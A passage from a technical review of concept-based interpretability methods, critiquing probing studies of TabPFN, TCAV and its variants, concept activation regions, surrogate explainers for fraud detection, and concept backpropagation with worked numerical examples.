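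That may be right, but the failure is a little odd, because a linear probe with more inputs than examples can usually reproduce its training labels exactly, even random ones. A table with 100 rows, three tokens per row and 192 numbers per token would give the probe 57,600 inputs, so unless there were tens of thousands of tables, the fitting procedure probably limited the probe too. The rows of a table also have no natural order, so the same probe input comes from unrelated rows in different tables.

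Gupta and colleagues then merged the tables into one and added a switch column, whose value indicated which pair of coefficients applied to the row. Each held-out row was now one example, and the probe's input was the activations of all the row's tokens except the switch. The probe recovered the coefficients well, and its performance rose sharply at layer 6. But TabPFN passes information between columns, so the other tokens can contain traces of the switch. A probe that can distinguish the groups of rows can memorize the coefficient of each group. They think their probes likely relied on such traces. Testing the probe on coefficient pairs absent from its training would help show whether it did, as would training it to predict a random number assigned to each switch value.

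They also found that scores fell when they added hidden layers to the probe, and took this as evidence that the encoding is linear. This evidence is weak because a larger probe can represent everything a linear one can, so its lower score on new rows may just mean that it overfitted or trained badly.

Their best-known result concerns $z=ab+c$. A linear probe could read the product $ab$ from the middle layers, with its score again rising sharply at layer 6. The researchers infer that TabPFN works through the formula in order, multiplying first and adding afterwards. The trouble is that $ab=z-c$. Let $h$ be the activations of a layer, and suppose that one linear probe reads the answer from them and another reads the input $c$:

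$$w_z\cdot h+t_z=z,\qquad w_c\cdot h+t_c=c .$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$(w_z-w_c)\cdot h+(t_z-t_c)=z-c=ab .$$

This is a linear probe for the product, and it exists whether or not the network multiplied $a$ by $b$ as a separate step. Small errors in predicting $z$ and $c$ make it only slightly less accurate. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, an $r^2$ of 0.99 for $z$ and 0.999 for $c$ guarantees an $r^2$ of at least 0.97 for $ab$.

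The order of the layers does not support the researchers' reading. The answer $z$ was readable by layer 5, one layer before the product probe improved sharply. When they probed only the answer token, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $ab$ also became readable at layer 5. If the network finished the product before adding $c$, we would expect the product to become readable first. They also mention that the product fades towards the end as the answer forms, but the probes for the answer and the inputs get worse at the last layer too.

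This does not rule out a separate multiplication, since the network might multiply and add within one layer, or encode the product earlier in a form that a linear probe misses. A formula such as $z=(ab)^2+c$ would be a fairer test, because subtracting $c$ gives $(ab)^2$, which has no linear relation to $ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are symmetric around zero.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), a team led by a different Gupta, went on to intervene in the network. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, they used the same formula with a later version, TabPFN-2.5, and switched off attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time. One head in the first layer mattered about five times as much as any other, though its effect was still small, at 0.076 standard deviations. This shows that the prediction depends on that head, but not that the head multiplies. They also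 replaced all of a layer's activations with those from an undisturbed run, and recovered the right prediction at every layer. This was inevitable because everything after the replaced layer then receives the undisturbed values.

### When the predicted class becomes readable

Other researchers have probed tabular models for the class label instead of a named concept, and their results show that much depends on the choice of training rows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that average probe accuracy in TabPFN v2 rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9 across 49 datasets. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six models, including TabPFN v2, and got good predictions from early layers.

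Part of the disagreement may come from which rows the probes were trained on. Biloš and colleagues trained their probe on the labelled rows that TabPFN receives and tested it on the rows to predict. Balef and colleagues avoided training on labelled rows because the activations of those rows already contain the label. A probe trained on them can learn where the network stores a label it was given, which doesn't help with rows that have no label. Anyone probing for a concept related to the answer faces the same choice of training rows.

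Both teams also found information in forms that the rest of the network could not use. Balef and colleagues had to train a new output stage for each layer because the model's own did badly on early activations. When Biloš and colleagues disabled part of TabPFN's first layer, a probe trained on the original layer 9 activations lost 37.6 percentage points of accuracy, but a new probe trained on the altered activations still beat chance. Concept detection normally retrains the probe at every layer, which hides whether the rest of the network can use the information.

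### Single neurons and diagnosis codes

A probe combines many activations, whereas *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) tests whether any single neuron in TabPFN, meaning one activation in one layer, follows one medical concept. The study used records from a Boston hospital's emergency department. TabPFN received 64 columns, such as vital signs, complaints and earlier illnesses, and predicted one of four outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive care. The concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail, for example "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". Dropping codes with fewer than 100 cases left 24 broad, 282 intermediate and 354 detailed ones.

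Let $a_i$ be the activations of neuron $i$ across patients and $b_j$ the yes/no labels for code $j$. The first measure is

$$\text{saliency}(a_i,b_j)=\hat I(a_i,b_j),$$

where $\hat I$ is the normalised mutual information. It measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, and it can pick up relations that are not linear. The second measure is the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one code:

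$$\text{selectivity}(a_i,b_j)=\frac{\text{saliency}(a_i,b_j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{saliency}(a_i,b_c)} .$$

Selectivity depends heavily on the number of codes, $C$. A neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for one code and 0.01 for each of 23 others has a selectivity of 0.57. With 353 others at 0.01, its selectivity drops to 0.08, though the neuron is no less specialised. Knauer and colleagues point out this dependence, which explains why their broad codes scored as more selective than their detailed ones.

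The 4,608 neurons and 660 codes form about three million pairs, some of which will look related by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled the diagnoses among patients many times and recomputed both measures. They moved each patient's codes as a set, which preserved how often diagnoses occur together. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value would be 0.012. To allow for the number of pairs, they compared each real value with the highest value across all pairs in each shuffle, and then corrected again for using two measures.

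Less than 1% of the neurons passed, or at most 46. One in the first layer followed a code for disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and one near the end followed diseases of the circulatory system. Both concepts are close to columns that TabPFN receives as input. One column records fluid and electrolyte disorders, and those for cardiac arrhythmias and hypertension were among the four most closely related to the second neuron when circulatory disease was present. The shuffles rule out chance, but a neuron that merely copied such a column would also pass. The researchers compared their search with sparse probes, which missed the most selective pairs. Running the search on the raw columns and on an untrained TabPFN would show how many of these neurons' matches depend on training.

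An earlier study, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), used the same four outcomes and found a significant best match in two of them: a neuron for congenital malformations when predicting transfer to intensive care, and one for transport accidents when predicting hospital admission. Neither code is among the top matches in *ConceptTracer*. The model, the measures and the statistical test had all changed, so the difference is not a failed replication, but it gives little reason to trust any particular match. The earlier saliency measure ranked neurons by their mutual information with a code, so the top neuron for every code got the maximum score, however weak the relation. Even so, selectivity never exceeded 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

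### Versions of TabPFN

*ConceptTracer* names "TabPFN 6.3.2", which is the version number of the software package, not the model. The model was very likely TabPFN-2.5, which has the same 24 layers for classification and which the intervention study ran with package version 6.3.1.

| Study | Model | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Sethi and Kumar | TabPFN v2 | Coefficients, products, inputs and answers |
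| Knauer and Rodner | TabPFN v2 | Single neurons for diagnosis codes |
| Knauer and colleagues | Very likely TabPFN-2.5 | Single neurons for diagnosis codes |
| Gupta, Kumar and colleagues | TabPFN-2.5 | Components that the prediction needs |
| Biloš and colleagues | TabPFN v2 and two other models | Class labels |
| Balef and colleagues | Six models, including TabPFN v1, v2 and 2.5 | Class labels |

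TabPFN-3 followed in May 2026. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined its 24 main layers on 272 datasets in *When Does Depth Help?*, probing for class labels rather than named concepts. A linear probe could read the class well by layer 2. On 72 of the datasets, accuracy still rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer when each layer had its own readout.

Not all of the older concept studies carry over to TabPFN-3. According to the developer's technical report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model compresses each row into a single list of numbers before its main layers compare rows. The search for single neurons could run on those numbers much as before. But the switch-column experiment relied on leaving out the switch's own tokens, which isn't possible in TabPFN-3's main layers because they have no separate column tokens.

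## Measuring how much a prediction depends on a concept

A probe can find a concept in a layer even if the rest of the network does not use it. Suppose one layer of a bank's network has two activations. The first tracks an applicant's income and the second tracks whether the applicant is under 25. The loan score is three times the first activation. A probe can detect "under 25" perfectly from this layer. But the gradient of the score is (3, 0), so the derivative along the direction for age, (0, 1), is zero, which means the score does not respond to the layer's representation of age.

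TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept by taking the derivative of a class score along a concept activation vector. The calculation is the same for tables and text as for images. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the vector represents only the intended concept.

### TCAV on tables

Pendyala and Choi applied TCAV to TabNet, a network for tables that selects which columns to use at each of several steps. They fitted CAVs to the activations after every step. The original TCAV score, from Kim and colleagues, is the share of inputs with a positive derivative, but Pendyala and Choi average the derivatives. If four rows have derivatives of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, the share is 0.75, which suggests that the concept favours the class, while the average is −0.05, which suggests the opposite.

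They first tested six concepts on their artificial table, which has a million training rows. A row belongs to class 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have opposite signs. The two combinations of opposite signs should therefore favour class 1, the two combinations of equal signs should count against it, and "$X_5>0$" and "$X_{10}<0$" should make no difference. All four relevant concepts got scores with the expected signs for both classes. The linear classifiers did no better than guessing on the two irrelevant concepts, so the researchers dropped them.

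This test is weaker than it looks because a CAV that merely separated the two classes would also give the right signs. Every row with $X_1>0$ and $X_2<0$ belongs to class 1, while about two-thirds of the other rows belong to class 0. The experiment also did not include a concept that the network represents but does not use, since the irrelevant concepts could not be read from the activations.

The census table has no built-in correct answer to compare the TCAV scores with. The network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the five concepts were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. In the training data, the share of low earners is highest among people under 25 and falls in the order listed. The TCAV scores followed the same order, both with CAVs fitted to real rows and with CAVs fitted to rows from a generative model.

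Pendyala and Choi conclude that the scores reveal biases in the training data. That seems a fair description of the data, but it gives little information about which columns the network relies on. A CAV for "under 25" can reflect marital status and working hours as well as age, so a network that responded only to those two columns could produce a similar ranking.

### A fairness measure for each layer

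Pendyala and Choi also turned TCAV into a measure of fairness. They fit one CAV for "female" and another for "male", and call a classifier fair at a layer if its predictions are equally sensitive to both:

$$\big|\mathrm{TCAV}_{\text{female},k,l}-\mathrm{TCAV}_{\text{male},k,l}\big|=0\quad\text{for every class }k .$$

The second CAV adds little when a table has only two values for sex, because the positive examples for "female" are the negative examples for "male". Swapping the two sets reverses the direction of the classifier, so the male score is the negative of the female score, and the difference between them is twice the size of either. The definition then requires the average derivative along a single CAV to be zero.

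In a second version, the classifier counts as fair if the angle between the gradient and the CAV, averaged over inputs, is 90 degrees. But opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If the angle is 60 degrees for half of the people and 120 degrees for the other half, the classifier passes, although being female raises the score for the first half and lowers it for the second.

The researchers compared both versions with demographic parity, a common standard that looks only at outcomes. It requires the gap

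$$\epsilon=\Pr(\text{predicted above \$50,000}\mid\text{female})-\Pr(\text{predicted above \$50,000}\mid\text{male})$$

to be zero. If a model predicts a high income for 20% of women and 30% of men, the gap is −0.1. They altered the census data to make the gap larger or smaller and trained a TabNet on each version. When the gap was strongly negative, the score for "female" was strongly negative and the score for "male" strongly positive. Both moved towards zero as the gap closed.

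The evidence comes from one table, and Pendyala and Choi do not prove that the two standards must agree. The standards can give different results if, for example, the women in a table have more education than the men. A network could then penalise being female and still predict high incomes for equal shares of both. But the CAV version gives a value for each layer, which could help locate where a bias enters. It does not distinguish a response to sex itself from a response to something correlated with it, such as occupation. Pendyala and Choi leave the search for such proxies to future work.

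### TCAV on texts

Most careful uses of TCAV on text involve classifiers of abusive language. A classifier may recognise slurs but miss insinuations, so researchers would like to test it on explicit and implicit abuse separately. Labelling a large test set of each is expensive. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) instead uses a small number of hand-labelled examples of explicit and implicit racism related to COVID-19 to compute the classifier's sensitivity to each concept. A score of 0.6 for implicit abuse is hard to interpret alone, but it would be more informative next to a score of 0.95 for explicit abuse.

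*Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) examines how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment, and changes two steps of the original method. It averages the activations of randomly chosen concept examples instead of fitting a classifier, and repeats this with different random choices to get many CAVs. It then computes derivatives for 1,000 random tweets instead of the members of one class, so the scores describe the toxicity classifier's response to ordinary text.

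An average of this kind reflects both what distinguishes the concept and what all the examples share with other texts, such as being in English, and either could produce a positive derivative. The study therefore builds a "random concept" from random examples in the same way, and counts a concept as important only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random concept.

Neither the share of positive derivatives nor a significance test measures how strong an effect is. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers* (2023) adds a second score that accounts for the size of the positive derivatives. The analyst can then see whether a concept pushes predictions towards the "abusive" label consistently, strongly, or both.

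### Concepts that form several clusters

All of these methods represent a concept by one direction, which fails when the concept's examples lie in separate clusters with other examples between them. In the bank's table, "pays rent or has a mortgage, but not both" covers two kinds of customer. Suppose that a layer places customers who only pay rent at (1, 0), those who only have a mortgage at (0, 1), those with neither at (0, 0) and those with both at (1, 1). The average positive example and the average negative example are then both at (0.5, 0.5), so no single direction separates the two groups.

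Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of the activation space, which they call a concept activation region. They start from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two points are close together. A common choice is $\kappa(h,h')=e^{-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ controls how fast closeness fades with distance. The concept density at a point $h$ is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

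$$\rho^c(h)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(h,f_l(x^{c,n})\big)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(h,f_l(x^{\neg c,n})\big).$$

For a renter at (1, 0) with $\gamma=1$, the closeness is 1 to the other renters and 0.14 to the mortgage holders at the opposite corner, which averages to 0.57. Both kinds of negative customer are one side of the square away, with a closeness of 0.37. The density is therefore 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20. The same calculation at a negative corner gives −0.20, so the sign of the density identifies the concept correctly at all four corners.

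To draw the region's boundary, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which also compares a new point with the examples through the kernel but learns a separate weight for each example. The region $\mathcal H^c$ contains all points that the classifier labels positive. Their importance score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside it:

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{c,k}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : f_l(x)\in\mathcal H^c\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

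This formula measures how often a class's inputs have the concept, based on the layer's activations. It contains no gradient and does not depend on what the network computes after that layer. In the bank example at the start of this section, a TCAR score for "under 25" would be high for any class with many young applicants, even though the loan score does not respond to age.

In the main comparison with TCAV, the researchers correlated each method's scores for every pair of class and concept with the true share of the class that has the concept. On the heartbeat recordings, the correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV. They had fitted each TCAR region to 200 positive and 200 negative heartbeats. But two classes and four concepts give only eight pairs, and the true share should be zero for the four that involve normal heartbeats, because all the concepts describe abnormal ones.

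The true share of examples that contain a concept is also the wrong target for a measure of dependence. Fusion beats, one of the four concepts, are rare even among abnormal beats. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat it as an advantage of TCAR that its score reflects this rarity and TCAV's does not. But if signs of a fusion beat always push the network towards "abnormal", a TCAV score near 1 is correct, because TCAV measures how often the concept pushes the network towards a class.

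The regions detected concepts better than flat boundaries did, especially in later layers. The researchers suggest this is because later layers have fewer activations. The last hidden layer of the heartbeat network has only 32, and separating 400 examples with a flat boundary is hard in so few dimensions.

For the prostate-cancer network, which takes tabular data, they used a flat boundary after all. For each grade, they fitted a support vector classifier with a linear kernel to 250 men with that grade and 250 without it. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on 100 other men, and TCAR scores linked higher grades with death. The researchers conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system.

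A probe on the raw columns might have done nearly as well. The network received its five variables as 21 inputs, which suggests that each Gleason score had one yes/no column per value. Grade 2 is then a linear rule, since it requires the columns "primary score is 3" and "secondary score is 4" to add up to 2. Grades 1, 3 and 5 are also linear rules, but grade 4 is not, since its scores can add up to 8 in any of three ways.

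The researchers describe their small text experiment as a toy. They trained a network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, then collected 90 sentences with positive adjectives and, as negative examples, 90 lines of poetry without such adjectives. The region classifier was right on about 52 of 60 new sentences (87%). With so few sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 78% and 95%. The test sentences also came from the same two sources, so a classifier that only told prose from verse could also have scored well.

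Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a way to bring the gradient back, though they do not test it in these experiments. The gradient of the density, $\nabla\rho^c(h)$, points towards more of the concept from wherever $h$ is, so it can serve as a CAV that changes from place to place. The sensitivity of class $k$ becomes

$$S_{c,k,l}(x)=\nabla\rho^c\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

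For a customer without a mortgage, this local CAV points towards paying rent; for a customer with one, it points away from it, as the concept requires.

### Surrogates for models without gradients

Many of the best models for tabular data are sums of small decision trees. A tree's output jumps at thresholds and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is almost always zero, and it has no layers in which to fit a CAV. One workaround is to train a surrogate, a second model that approximates the first model's output in terms of concepts.

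*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) uses a surrogate model to explain fraud detection at an online retailer. On 5.5 million transactions, with 5% of legitimate purchases flagged, boosted trees caught 68.3% of fraud, compared with 65.6% for a neural network and 60.6% for a network that had to predict through concepts. The surrogate lets the retailer keep the trees and still get an explanation.

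Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in a small sample of transactions. The researchers used these labels to train models that labelled the rest, since nobody could read hundreds of thousands of transactions by hand. They then trained a surrogate with two parts. One predicts the probability $\hat c_i$ that each concept is present, and the other computes weights $\alpha_i$ that are positive and add up to 1. The imitated fraud score is

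$$\hat y=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat c_i .$$

Bento and colleagues define fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the original model's. They also measure how well the surrogate ranks transactions by each concept, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 50% for random guessing.

| Surrogate | Fidelity to trees | Concept AUC | Fidelity to network | Concept AUC |
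|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the score only | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
| Both parts trained together | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| Concepts trained first, then weights | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |

A fidelity of 91.43% means the surrogate's score is off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether this is good depends on how much the original scores vary. If they all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have a fidelity of at least 90%. The researchers tested on the transactions that an earlier fraud system had classified with the least certainty, so a constant score would have been a useful baseline, but they did not include one.

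The weights come from a network that receives the whole transaction, so they can carry information that the concepts lack. If "suspicious address" has a probability of 0.9 and "unusually large order" a probability of 0.1, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a fraud score of 0.7, and swapping the weights gives 0.3. The surrogate can match almost any score between 0.1 and 0.9 without changing either concept's probability. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that the original model depends on these concepts. The formula also has no negative contributions, so a reassuring concept such as "long-standing customer" can lower the score only by taking weight away from the others.

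In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) used the same fraud data and added causal links between the concepts. Their surrogate needs a graph with arrows showing which concepts influence others and which influence the fraud score. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data. The experiments used three such algorithms, as well as a graph without links between concepts.

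The surrogate computes each concept from its causes in the graph. With $\ell(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of a probability, the rule is

$$\ell(\hat c_k)=b_k+\ell(u_k)+\sum_{j\to k}w_{jk}\,\ell(\hat c_j).$$

Here $u_k$ is the part of concept $k$ that its causes do not explain. A network predicts $u_k$ from the transaction, and training pushes the $u$ terms to be independent of one another. The fraud score is computed the same way, but without a $u$ term. To find a concept's effect on one transaction, the surrogate sets the concept to present or absent, regardless of its causes, and computes the change in the fraud score.

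Suppose that "new account" influences "unusual order" with a weight of 0.5 and the fraud score with a weight of 1, and that "unusual order" influences the fraud score with a weight of 2. Raising the log-odds of "new account" by 1 then raises those of the fraud score by 1 directly and by 0.5 × 2 = 1 through "unusual order", for a total effect of 2. Moreira and colleagues call their measure a total effect, but they instruct readers to keep all the other concepts fixed when recomputing the score. Following this instruction literally gives only the direct effect of 1, which ignores the links between concepts.

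Moreira and colleagues report that their method has higher fidelity than other concept-based explainers, both on the fraud data and on bird photographs. In one version of the method, the network that sets the weights for each transaction receives the original model's score as an input. They added this input to improve fidelity, and it surely does, since the surrogate no longer has to derive the score from the concepts. The version with one fixed set of weights for all transactions is a better test of whether the concepts suffice.

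### Random examples and significance tests

The most common objection to CAVs is that they change with the random examples used to fit them. The standard response is to refit them many times and run a t-test on the scores. Nicolson and colleagues compare the average score with that of CAVs fitted to two random sets, rather than with 0.5. These two baselines are usually similar. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.7 into about 0.3, so random scores should average about 0.5.

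A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. If 500 refits have an average score of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03, although the concept has almost no consistent effect. The refits also reuse the same concept examples, so the test does not show how the score would change with different ones. *Towards Procedural Fairness* partly fixes this by drawing a new subset of concept examples each time.

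Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) trace much of the variation to the type of classifier in *E-TCAV*. A support vector machine places its boundary according to the few examples closest to it, so a handful of unusual random examples can change the CAV's direction. Aslam and colleagues recommend using the difference between the average activations of the two sets as the CAV instead. The concept density of Crabbé and van der Schaar gives the same result with a linear kernel. On a RoBERTa network that classifies Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, using the difference in averages lowered the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.162 to 0.000.

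A stable CAV may still represent something other than the intended concept. For the concepts "insult" and "obscene", Aslam and colleagues took positive examples from Wikipedia comments and negative examples from tweets. The CAVs may therefore partly separate Wikipedia from Twitter. A test against random CAVs would not detect this if both random sets consisted of tweets, since those CAVs would not reflect any difference between the two sites. A better control would be a CAV that separates harmless Wikipedia comments from tweets.

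### Disagreement between layers

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues trained an image network on simple coloured shapes and found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so poor detection does not explain the contradiction. Nicolson and colleagues also proved that two CAVs from different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats along the direction of the first CAV, which real networks are unlikely to do.

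To see how common such contradictions are, they scored each pair of class and concept from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when all layers agree. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a sample of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the shape pairs and 14% of the ImageNet pairs. They advise fitting CAVs at several layers and drawing no firm conclusion when the layers disagree.

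Aslam and colleagues are more optimistic, but about a narrower question. They compare only the last few layers with the penultimate one, meaning the last point after which the network computes just a weighted sum. At that point the score for class $k$ is $w_k\cdot a+b_k$, so its gradient is $w_k$ for every input $a$, and the derivative along a CAV is always

$$S_{C,k}=w_k\cdot v_C .$$

If this number is positive, every input counts as positive and the TCAV score for a single CAV is 1. Otherwise the score is 0. A score at this layer therefore cannot show that a concept matters for some inputs and not for others. However, it takes little computation because the analyst needs no inputs from the class. The researchers propose using it in place of the scores at the preceding layers.

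The study measures agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. In the RoBERTa network, the only text model in the study, agreement with the penultimate layer was 1.000 at each of the five layers tested with differences of averages, and between 0.44 and 0.70 with support vector machines. The concepts were "insult", "obscene" and "neutral", the last represented by sentences ChatGPT wrote. Insults and obscenities are close to the definition of a toxic comment, which makes agreement between layers easy to reach.

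For image networks, agreement was mostly above 0.75 over the last four layers, with some large exceptions, such as 0.20 at the layer before the penultimate one in a network trained on faces. On ImageNet, support vector machines often gave better agreement than differences of averages, and the researchers recommend them for such complex tasks. A score can agree with the one at the penultimate layer and still be wrong, because a CAV that follows a correlate of the concept can do so at every layer.

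### Correlated concepts

When two concepts usually occur together, their CAVs tend to point in similar directions, and the score for one includes part of the effect of the other. This is a form of entanglement, in which a network represents a concept together with other properties. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a version of their shapes in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the class. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles among the 5,000 test images, so it was probably not relying on red.

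For example, suppose that the bank's applicants under 25 have lower incomes than older applicants, and that subtracting the older group's average activations from the younger group's gives (−0.6, 0.8). If the analyst uses this difference as the CAV, the derivative of the loan score is 3 × (−0.6) = −1.8 for every applicant. The loan score depends only on income, but the TCAV score for "under 25" is 0, which looks like strong evidence that youth counts against an applicant. A fitted classifier might have put less weight on income, because the second activation is enough to identify young applicants. Using differences of averages makes CAVs more stable, but it may also make them more vulnerable to correlates.

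Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and checking whether the results make sense. In a skin-cancer network, the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" versions of the same feature were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's CAV, although they should have been opposites. This was probably because they shared negative examples, pictures without the feature, so both CAVs partly represented the presence of the feature. With random pictures as negative examples, the pattern disappeared, but the classifiers then detected the medical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could support an explanation.

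The same check is easy to run on tabular data. An analyst could compare the CAV for "under 25" with those for "unmarried" and "works part-time" before drawing conclusions about age. High similarity would be a warning, but it would not show which of the three concepts the network uses.

A CAV can also capture where a concept appears in the input. When Nicolson and colleagues used only pictures with stripes on the left, the resulting CAV represented stripes on the left. They found preliminary evidence of similar effects in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If every example of "rude service" has the complaint in its last sentence, the CAV might partly represent a negative ending, so the analyst should vary where the complaint appears.

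### Small steps and large changes

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a concept, but people usually want to know what would happen if the concept were present or absent altogether. These effects can differ greatly. Suppose a fraud score is $\max(0,a-1)$, where $a$ is an activation that rises with the strangeness of an order. For an ordinary order with $a=0.5$, the derivative is zero, so the order does not count as positive in a TCAV score, even though raising $a$ by 1 would increase the fraud score by 0.5. If most orders are ordinary, the TCAV score would be low even for a concept that matters a great deal in the rare cases where it is strong.

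One alternative is to add up the gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at a single point. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention a version of TCAV that does this between an input's activations and those of a chosen baseline. In the example, a path from $a=0$ to $a=1.5$ would cross the threshold, so the total would include the increase of 0.5. The result depends on the baseline, and the points along the path may not correspond to any order that a customer could place.

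Longer steps also don't separate a concept from its correlates. A path along the bank's CAV for "under 25" would still lower the applicant's income. So neither version directly measures the causal concept effect, the change in the output caused by changing the concept in the process that produces the input.

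## Perturbing an input to see what the network takes a concept to be

A derivative along a CAV shows how a class score responds when a network's activations shift, but not which change to the input would cause that shift. Hammersborg and Strümke's method, concept backpropagation, searches for the smallest change to the input that brings a probe's output to a chosen value. If a probe for "bedrooms per person" responds to rooms of every kind, the search should add rooms as well as bedrooms.

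### The search

The analyst trains a probe on one layer, as for concept detection, and then freezes both the network and the probe. Write $s$ for the input, $s^*$ for the change, $s\odot s^*$ for the changed input, $L$ for the layer's activations, $P$ for the probe's output and $o$ for the target. Gradient descent then adjusts only $s^*$, to minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\big|P\big(L(s\odot s^*)\big)-o\big|+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{dist}(s,s^*).$$

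The first term measures how far the probe's output is from the target, and the second measures the size of the change. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. The type of input determines how to apply a change and how to measure its size.

| Input | Changed input | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Table row | $s+s^*$ | $\lVert s^*\rVert_2$ |
| Image | $D(E(s)+s^*)$ | $\lVert D(E(s)+s^*)-s\rVert_2$ |
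| Chess position | $(s-s^-)+s^+$ | $c(s\odot s^*)+\lVert s^+\rVert_1+\lVert s^-\rVert_1$ |

For a table row, the search adds a number to each column, and the size of the change is the Euclidean length of that list of numbers. For an image, an autoencoder's encoder $E$ compresses the picture, the search changes the compressed version, and the decoder $D$ turns the result back into a picture. In chess, $s^-$ marks pieces to remove and $s^+$ marks pieces to add. The size of the change is the total number of pieces removed and added, plus a penalty $c$ from the network that recognises illegal positions.

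Hammersborg and Strümke tried two image concepts: whether a handwritten digit normally contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do, and how light a piece of clothing is. All the searches succeeded, but many of the resulting digits looked very different from the originals. For one piece of clothing, they kept $\lambda_1$ at 1 and raised $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 5, and the resulting pictures differed greatly. The autoencoder may also add side effects. If its decoder cannot draw a lighter coat without altering the collar, a changed collar is not evidence about the classifier.

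### Why an unrelated column moves

The search can change a column that the concept does not involve. Suppose the probe's output is a weighted sum of three columns, with weights of 0.5 for bedrooms, −0.2 for occupants and 0.1 for rooms. A weighted sum can only approximate a ratio, and including rooms may improve the approximation because homes with more bedrooms tend to have more rooms.

The analyst wants to raise the output by 0.6. Adding 1.2 bedrooms would do it, and so would adding 6 rooms. The shortest change $\delta$ points in the same direction as the weights $w$:

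$$\delta=\frac{0.6}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w=\frac{0.6}{0.25+0.04+0.01}\,(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.1)=(1.0,\,-0.4,\,0.2).$$

The search therefore adds 0.2 rooms, although the ratio does not include rooms. If the analyst held rooms fixed, the shortest change would be about (1.03, −0.41, 0), less than 2% longer. A side effect can thus appear even when it barely shortens the change.

The probe's output and the actual concept also change by different amounts. In a home with one bedroom and three occupants, the perturbation raises bedrooms per person by 0.44, from 0.33 to 0.77, but raises the probe's output by 0.6.

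The shortest change also depends on the units of the inputs. If the table counted occupants in tens, their weight would be −2, and the shortest change would be about (0.07, −0.28, 0.01), which would remove 2.8 people and add almost no bedrooms. The probe would still give every home the same output.

The calculation so far assumes that the search must reach the target. The actual objective weighs reaching it against the size of the change. A change of length $r$ in the best direction raises the output by $r\lVert w\rVert$, so until the output reaches the target, the objective equals

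$$\lambda_1\big(0.6-r\lVert w\rVert\big)+\lambda_2 r=0.6\,\lambda_1+r\big(\lambda_2-\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert\big).$$

This objective falls as $r$ grows only if $\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert>\lambda_2$, in which case the best choice is to go all the way to the target. If $\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert<\lambda_2$, the best choice is to change nothing. Here $\lVert w\rVert$ is about 0.55. With both constants equal to 1, as in Hammersborg and Strümke's formula for tables, the objective is 0.6 for the unchanged row and about 1.10 for the full change, so the row stays as it is. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the probe does not use any of the three columns. In a real network the slope varies from place to place, so the search can also stop partway.

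### Bedrooms per person in California

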